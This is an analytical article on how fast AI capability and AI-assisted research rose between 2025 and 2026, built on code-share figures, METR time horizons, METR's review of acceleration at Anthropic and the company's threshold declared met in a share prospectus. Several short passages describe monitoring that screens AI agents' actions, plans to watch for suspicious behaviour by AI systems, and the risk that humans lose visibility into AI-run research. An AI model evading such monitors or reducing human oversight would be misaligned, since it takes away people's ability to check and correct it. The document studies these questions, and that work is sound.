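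Those figures are for established projects, and they rose by two to three percentage points a month. Robbes and colleagues also examined projects created after late August 2025, and 72–76% of those showed traces of AI use. AI assisted with close to 30% of commits in the typical new project, compared with about 10% in the typical older one. The comparison may exaggerate the gap because the sample included only projects with at least 100 commits, and a young project reaches that number faster with agents. Many of the new projects were also tools for AI coding.

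Still, the gap suggests one way people could miss the change. A programmer who stayed on an established project would have seen agents arrive slowly or not at all, while much of the new software around them was written with agents from the start.

### The same rise seen weekly and yearly

Anthropic has published only the first and last figures in its series for Claude's share of merged code, so how the share rose between them is unknown. The following is a hypothetical illustration of that rise.

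If Claude's share of the code followed a logistic curve (an S-curve), it would have risen slowly at first, fastest at 50% and slowly again near the top. On such a curve, the ratio of Claude's lines to everyone else's grows by the same percentage every month. A rise from 3% in late February 2025 to 80% in mid-May 2026 takes that ratio from 0.031 to 4, a 129-fold increase over 14.6 months, or 39% a month. The share would then have passed 50% in early January 2026 and never risen by more than about 8 percentage points in a month.

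The results change little if the starting share is 2% or 5% instead. At 2%, the halfway point moves to mid-January and the fastest monthly rise is 9 points; at 5%, the halfway point moves to late December and the fastest rise is 7 points.

On this curve, people who checked at different intervals would see very different changes:

| How often someone looks | Largest change between two looks |
|---|---|
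| Every week | 2 points |
| Every month | 8 points |
| Every three months | 24 points |
| Every year, in mid-May | 73 points (from 7% to 80%) |

At its fastest, Claude's share of the code rose two percentage points a week. An engineer who used it every week could easily have missed the increase because tasks also varied from week to week. A board or committee that met each May would have seen the share go from 7% at one meeting to 80% at the next. It would have missed the months when there was still time to discuss the change before Claude wrote most of the code.

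The illustration assumes a smooth curve, so it isn't evidence that the real rise was smooth. Claude's share could have jumped 30 points over Christmas 2025 and still ended at 80% in May, and a weekly user would have noticed such a jump. The bends in code per engineer are a reason to suspect that the real rise was less even than the curve.

The share at Google rose more slowly, by 50 points in 18 months, or under 3 points a month, but the rise sped up. If "fall 2025" means October, the share gained about 5 points in the first six months, 20 in the next six and 25 in the last six.

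The public learned Google's figures only about twice a year, so it saw the last two changes as jumps of 20 and 25 percentage points. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called the trajectory fast and noted that Meta was aiming for similar levels by mid-year. Engineers could have missed the change because each step was small, but that explains less well why anyone who followed the companies' announcements would have missed it.

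### Why a share of code is not a share of research

AI can write 80% of a company's code without doing 80% of the work of building the next model. Anthropic divides that work into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which consists of deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. A researcher might spend a week deciding on an experiment that takes 200 lines of code. If Claude then writes all 200, AI's share of the code for that experiment is 100%, even though the researcher did a week of the work. How much of the research AI leads has to be measured separately.

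Much of the code has little to do with research. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service for outside developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes added to Claude's output, but they were maintenance on an existing product. Anthropic reports that staff also use Claude for other cleanup they would otherwise have kept putting off.

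Even within programming, AI can write a large share of the code while output changes only a little. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that when a developer goes from using no AI to having it write 29% of their code, their commits rise by only 3.6%. Errors in the classifier probably make that estimate too low, and experiments have found larger effects, but these are also well below 29%.

Faster coding also speeds up only part of the work of improving a model, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding took half the total time and AI made it eight times as fast, the whole process would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

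## Whether capability and research speed rose smoothly or in steps

How much code AI writes depends on what companies ask of it as well as on how good it is, so that amount alone can't show whether the models improved smoothly. Showing that requires a scale that covers both a 2023 chatbot and a 2026 agent, and most tests become too easy to cover that range. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon ace each test, someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the two sets of scores. The research organisation METR addressed this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a person.

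### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to models, and uses the time people need as the measure of a task's difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is in human working time, so it doesn't show how long the model takes.

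The original suite combined three sets of tasks: 66 single steps of software work lasting one to 30 seconds, research problems from RE-Bench on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, and HCAST, which supplied most of the tasks in between. Coverage of that middle range was thin. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks of two to four hours that contributed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result, most of them cybersecurity contests, and points out that a company could raise its models' horizon by training on such contests.

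In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are also unrealistic because a computer scores all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require using a scarce resource sparingly. He also thinks the people whose times served as the human baseline were too few and too closely connected to METR.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in those human times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate, which matters more for gradualness, is more reliable than any single horizon value. The analysis could not test whether stronger programmers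 had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the growth rate too.

### The series from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Most of the values below come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder), the value for Claude Mythos Preview from *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus), and the value for GPT-6 Astra from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

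| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Upper limit above 20 hours; older task suite |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Interval of 5 to 66 hours |
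| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured by May 2026 | 16 hours | Near the limit of the suite |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Newer suite with longer tasks |

On these round numbers, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6, and every four months from Opus 4.6 to Astra. The trend has one clear bend, somewhere around the arrival of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason before answering. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had thought very fast progress was possible that year but found no very large jumps.

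In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but they made progress look faster. *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once a training method behind much of the gain made up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR also revised its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12.

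*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, covers public models and adds tasks much longer than the old ones. Faisal, citing a report by The Information, says the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

The update also covers tasks that call for judgment, on which models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit Salvaggio's doubt that skill at checkable tasks carries over to research.

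Newer models were already out by then. Zvi's *AI #196* mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as well as Gemini Neon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time to measure a release, or may not measure it at all.

The series shows no leap in November 2025, when many programmers felt one. From GPT-5 in August to Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.6, slightly less than a steady four-month doubling would have produced, although the two values come from different task suites. The Decoder reported that at an 80% success rate Opus 4.5 managed only 27-minute tasks, about the same as older models. More generally, Marcus thinks the 50% bar is far too low to show anything about reliability.

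### How steady progress can feel like a jump

Reliability can still help explain the programmers' experience, because small improvements at each step compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 13% of such tasks. Raising that rate to 99.5% means it will finish about 61%.

| Success at each step | 10-step task | 100-step task |
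|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 98.5% | 86% | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Someone who uses the agent for short jobs sees only a slight improvement, because it was already good at them, and keeps working the same way. On long jobs, its success rate rises from 13% to 61%. At 13%, it's usually quicker to do the job yourself, but at 61% it may be worth starting the agent and checking the result, so someone who tries it on long jobs changes how they work.

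The same arithmetic explains how a time horizon can grow so fast. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing one of about 138 steps, so a gain of one and a half percentage points per step quadruples its horizon.

Real agents can catch their own mistakes, and some steps are much harder than others. If every step were equally likely to fail, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was nearly 11 times as long.

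This effect alone doesn't explain why people who used the tools every day dated a change to the same few weeks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so success on the 100-step task would rise by about seven percentage points a month. That would surprise someone who had last tried such a task in the spring, but daily users would have seen gradual improvement. Either the tools improved faster on everyday work than on METR's tasks, or people had started giving them longer jobs.

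### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A time horizon measures what models can do, not whether AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders can hardly answer that second question because the evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic invited METR to examine its evidence. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November.

METR's description of its access, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, covers test scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic denied a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

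METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is less certain, and its staff would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

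METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is a share of the extra speed, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9 and everything else for about 0.2. METR thought causes other than AI use had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

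Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the publishable part of the case that AI caused the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Researchers told METR that Claude had sped up their work, for example by letting them try many ideas at once. METR gave little weight to staff polls that put the gain far higher. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

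The public can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and publish its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other companies go faster.

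*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, gives three reasons why METR's estimate could be too high. METR may have underestimated causes other than AI, the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The estimate could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, if further automation adds speed, or if the index misses gains in real work. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

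### A single step or a steeper slope

Whether the data show an acceleration depends partly on which models are included. Zvi writes that if only public models are included, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord adjusted for that gain and found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before.

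If capability jumped only once, later models should sit a fixed distance above the old trend line, but if the pace itself has risen, each should sit further above it than the last. The evidence to tell these apart had to come from inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the company had three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and had finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. With data from the new internal models, METR estimated 1.9 times, and Zvi thinks the single-jump explanation no longer works.

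Three extra points are too few to settle Ord's objection. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's case that Anthropic hadn't redacted. That may be right, but outsiders can't judge between him and Ord without seeing the redacted part.

Another objection is that Anthropic was catching up, and its acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of it came from AI.

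OpenAI's figures offer some support for the catch-up view. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Epoch's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is far less than double Epoch's, even though OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily.

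A smooth index can also hide steps in its components. In November OpenAI published perplexity figures for a series of its models, measuring how badly they predict text before any further training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. On his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. Ord suspects this pattern is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

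### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI also track how much research work their models can do. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has six levels, from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, with people overseeing it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

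Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The scale can also make smooth improvement look sudden, because if a lot of work sits just below AL4, a small gain in ability can raise much of it to AL4 at once. The 26% is therefore good evidence that a lot of work reached AL4 in six months, but it only weakly supports a sudden gain in Claude's abilities.

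*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on the shorter ones, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

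The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. The figures understate the gain if staff kept giving agents harder work, but overstate it if staff learned which jobs suit an agent.

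Use of the agents rose more abruptly than their success did. The median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and the 90th-percentile figure doubled to $23,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more activity doesn't prove science is going faster. Some tasks the agents appeared to have finished contained mistakes that took people a lot of work to correct.

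Naam, who is sceptical of forecasts based on METR's chart, draws a much less dramatic conclusion from the same data. He looks at the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. That was four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, but on real work it was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

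Some of the gap comes from how people set the task times, since METR's are for generally skilled programmers and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. But that can't explain all of it, because Naam estimates that METR-style projections for current models exceed the real figures by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. His result is compatible with OpenAI's, because agents can get much better at sometimes finishing a half-day job while still failing too often at a half-hour one. The change has been slow for anyone who needs work they can rely on without checking.

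The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also tested agents on a piece of real AI research, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In 82 recorded steps since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up overall and roughly 4% per step on average. In July 2026 METR reported results for six models, each given an already well-optimised version to improve and a budget of up to $10,000. The two best were GPT-5.5, which sped up training by about 1%, and Opus 4.8, which sped it up by about 1.5%. People spend an estimated $2,500 on each 1%, so the agents were no cheaper, although both models are older than the ones behind METR's November findings.

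### Why a faster pace shows up late

A sudden change in pace doesn't produce a sudden change in level. A car that speeds up from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour is at first only slightly further along the road than it would have been. Similarly, if a capability index that normally rises 15 points a year doubles its pace overnight, a month later it is only 1.25 points higher than it would have been.

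| Months after the change | Rise at the old pace | Rise at the new pace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 points | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 7.5 points | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 12 | 15 points | 30 points | 15 points |

The gap is harder to see the more models differ for other reasons. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. That is a difference of about five points, as a doubled pace would produce. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, or from about six points below the central estimate to 12 above it. The result expected at the old pace was well inside that range, and so is the whole six-month gap in the table.

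Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. An index built from many benchmarks is steadier than a single time horizon, but METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 even with a year of data and the internal models.

Other early signals were ambiguous too. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reported that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight times in early 2026. Total growth would have sped up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's had, because OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic's staff were also reporting large productivity gains by then, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more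 productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making their labour four times as fast.

The estimates then climbed within a few weeks. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.5 times or more in its September document for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5, and METR estimated 1.9 times in its November report. METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025, so outsiders got an independent estimate about a year after it began. Even specialists had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had found no large jumps in 2025, had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong.

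Part of the delay came from what Anthropic chose to publish. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Another part came from watching for full automation of research. In May, METR (2026) had found the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report inadequately supported. One of its criticisms was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

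## How one company's preset threshold came to be declared met in November 2026

When AI improves gradually, there is no obvious day to react. One remedy is to pick a level in advance, write down what will follow when AI reaches it, and keep measuring. Anthropic did this for AI's effect on its own research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for handling catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's actions between August and November 2026 are a test of this remedy.

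### The threshold and the planned response

Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in either of two ways, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, who quotes the policy. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it says it is not close to doing. Or AI could double the pace at which its models' capabilities improve. For the pace to count as doubled, Anthropic must make "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at its earlier rate. These conditions also apply:

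- Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.
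- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

Doubling the pace of progress is a much higher bar than doubling productivity. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, at a time when METR put the pace of progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

Anthropic plans to respond by working towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record critical AI development work and use AI to search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans to do ambitious security research and to test systematically whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. It aims to make its internal testing better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards)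 than all participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

The date of a crossing matters because these steps have a deadline. Rodriguez says Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold, so the steps were due in July if it reached the threshold then.

None of them is a pause. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged never to train more capable models without adequate safeguards already in place, but it removed that pledge in February 2026, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Since then, the policy has called for a pause only if Anthropic is leading the field and faces a material risk of catastrophe. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

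### Eight documents in three months

A system card is the technical document a company publishes with a new model. This section takes the acceleration estimates in the Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cards from Zvi, and most of the other wording from Zinner.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report, covering the period to 15 July | Acceleration is below a factor of 2, so Anthropic has not met it |
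| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Acceleration is at least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Acceleration is about 1.7 times |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | Anthropic may not identify an acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it, but has designated no current model as exceeding it |
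| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The mid-July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

Most coverage of the August report led on the risk of misaligned models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but a blog review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was less confident in that rating than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, though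 it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

Anthropic handled uncertainty more cautiously elsewhere in the same report. According to the broker Webull's news page, it raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" even though its arguments would probably still have supported the old rating. It also began acting as though its models could significantly help people obtain chemical or biological weapons. It could likewise have acted as though research acceleration had crossed the threshold while it checked.

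In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible that [Anthropic] had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR had read a private version of the August report, and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

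No available measurement can separate 1.97 from 2. On an index that normally rises 15 points a year, the two differ by less than half a point after twelve months. METR's interval for its own later estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. "Less than a factor of 2" was consistent with the private figures, but a reader of the public report couldn't have known how close they were to 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. After reading the policy and her colleagues' wider assessment, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

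Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and Zinner compares that version with the two that followed. In the first, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists "new AI safety text" and the third-quarter results among the changes.

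Anthropic also told investors on 2 November that AI might speed up development so much that the company could not build and test safeguards fast enough, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report. The company did not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it was considering policy changes to keep people in control of that work.

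Eight days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It wrote that the determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed its earlier statement that it had designated no current model. The same amendment set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for a sale that could raise up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

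So investors learned that the threshold had been crossed from a paragraph in Anthropic's share prospectus. Anthropic had to revise the prospectus anyway to add its results and price range, which may be why the public can follow its changing view almost week by week. A company that wasn't selling shares could have waited until its next risk report to disclose this.

### A filing date but no date of occurrence

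Nobody has established when the crossing itself took place. There are at least four candidates:

- **October 2025.** METR dates the start of the faster pace to this month. But other causes probably played a large part at first, so Anthropic may not yet have met the condition that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- **By 15 July 2026.** METR considers this plausible, and most of the researchers closest to the evidence lean against it.
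- **October 2026.** METR's best estimate for this month is a pace of around twice the old one, mostly because of AI.
- **A date still to come.** Anthropic based its determination partly on future models. It did not tell investors which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Part of this spread comes from the definition, which, taken literally, compares a full year of progress with two years at the old pace. If the pace changed in October 2025, the first full year ended in October 2026, and at 1.9 times the old pace Anthropic would have made 1.9 years' worth of progress, slightly less than the two required. An earlier answer requires estimating the rate from fewer models, with a wider margin of error.

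No single model marked the crossing, either. The day before Anthropic said it had met the threshold, it judged that its newest released model had not. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole. But a company that looks for danger mainly when it releases a model can miss a change of pace, which may happen between releases or in models it never releases. The Indian Express attributes the acceleration METR described to unreleased models, and the August report had disclosed one, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release.

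The words "observe or expect" make the date even harder to determine. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but a company that expects its pace to double soon has arguably met it already. The difference between the two amendments may therefore reflect how confident Anthropic was in its own forecast. METR published its two reports between the amendments, but it is unknown whether they affected the decision. Outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating "forecasts of metrics for future models".

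### What Anthropic did about it

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, and a version of the same model called Fable 5.2, the day before the determination, and it went ahead with the share sale. In the amendment it wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and would publish further reports. It was still working out what to do, although it had already set out in its policy the steps to take at that point. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down in September, two months before the determination, so that can't have been a response to it.

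Some of the planned monitoring was already running in August, so it can't count as a result of the November determination. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once that month on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked every action before an agent could carry it out, and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards, and Anthropic passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. This covers part of what the policy describes as "eyes on everything", but the policy also applies to human insiders, and these figures are only for agents.

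On 5 November McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". The analysis would include where the company stood against the policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking. Five days later the company told investors where it stood on the threshold, without that analysis.

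Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. It told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is over, and a company that waits for proof will apply its safeguards too late for that research. Anthropic also warned that, as Claude does more of the research, the company "may lose visibility" into processes that people could find hard to understand and control. If so, later measurements may be less reliable than earlier ones, which is another reason to act on a forecast.

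The drawback of relying on a forecast is that it is easy to adjust. In August, Zvi predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He wanted companies to honour their thresholds even in cases they thought should not count. Anthropic's conduct in November only partly fits his prediction. It declared the threshold met based on what it expected, instead of waiting for clearer observations. But it was also considering changes to the policy. It said these were meant to preserve human control, but had not yet said what they would be.

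METR complained that the redactions left the public relying on its judgment more than it considered ideal. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence. Full disclosure might not settle the date, though. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

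### The same history under four thresholds

Anthropic could have set its threshold on a different measure. The table applies four thresholds to the same period.

| Threshold | When AI reached it | Why the date is uncertain | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes half of Anthropic's merged code | Around the turn of 2025–26 | The date assumes a smooth S-curve between the two published figures | June 2026 |
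| A model has an eight-hour time horizon at 50% success | February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours | By April 2026 |
| Claude leads a tenth of Anthropic's AI research and development | Between April and June 2026 | Public figures exist only for February and August | September 2026 |
| AI doubles the pace of progress at Anthropic | Plausibly by July 2026; declared in November | The estimates are close to 2, with wide margins | November 2026 |

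The dates when Claude began leading a tenth of the research are interpolated between February, when it led less than 1% of the work, and August, when it led 26%. Its share passed 10% in April if it rose in a straight line from 1%, or in June if it followed an S-curve, with slow growth at first.

The declaration in November came more than ten months after the first crossing. If time horizons double every four months, they grow nearly sixfold in ten months. A company that had promised to act when Claude wrote half its code would have had to act when models could handle tasks about a sixth as long as those they could handle in November. If it had instead promised to act when its pace doubled, it could have done nothing for most of 2026 without breaking its promise.

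The public learned of the crossings out of order. Claude's share of merged code probably passed half first, but Anthropic didn't publish a figure until about five months later, in the June post that Fortune (2026) described as viral. The public learned of the eight-hour horizon sooner because METR measures it without needing a company's internal records. For the other three thresholds in the table, outsiders had to wait for Anthropic to publish something or give METR access.

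Each measure has a weakness as a trigger. Code is easy to count, but a company can have AI write half its code without doing research much faster. A time horizon depends on the chosen success rate, and at 80% even Claude Mythos Preview, measured by May, had a horizon of only four hours. Anthropic's own models rate how much research Claude leads. A doubled pace is the closest of the four to what people fear, since it leaves less time to make each model safe before the next one arrives. But it takes the longest to show up and depends on data that a company has commercial reasons to hide.

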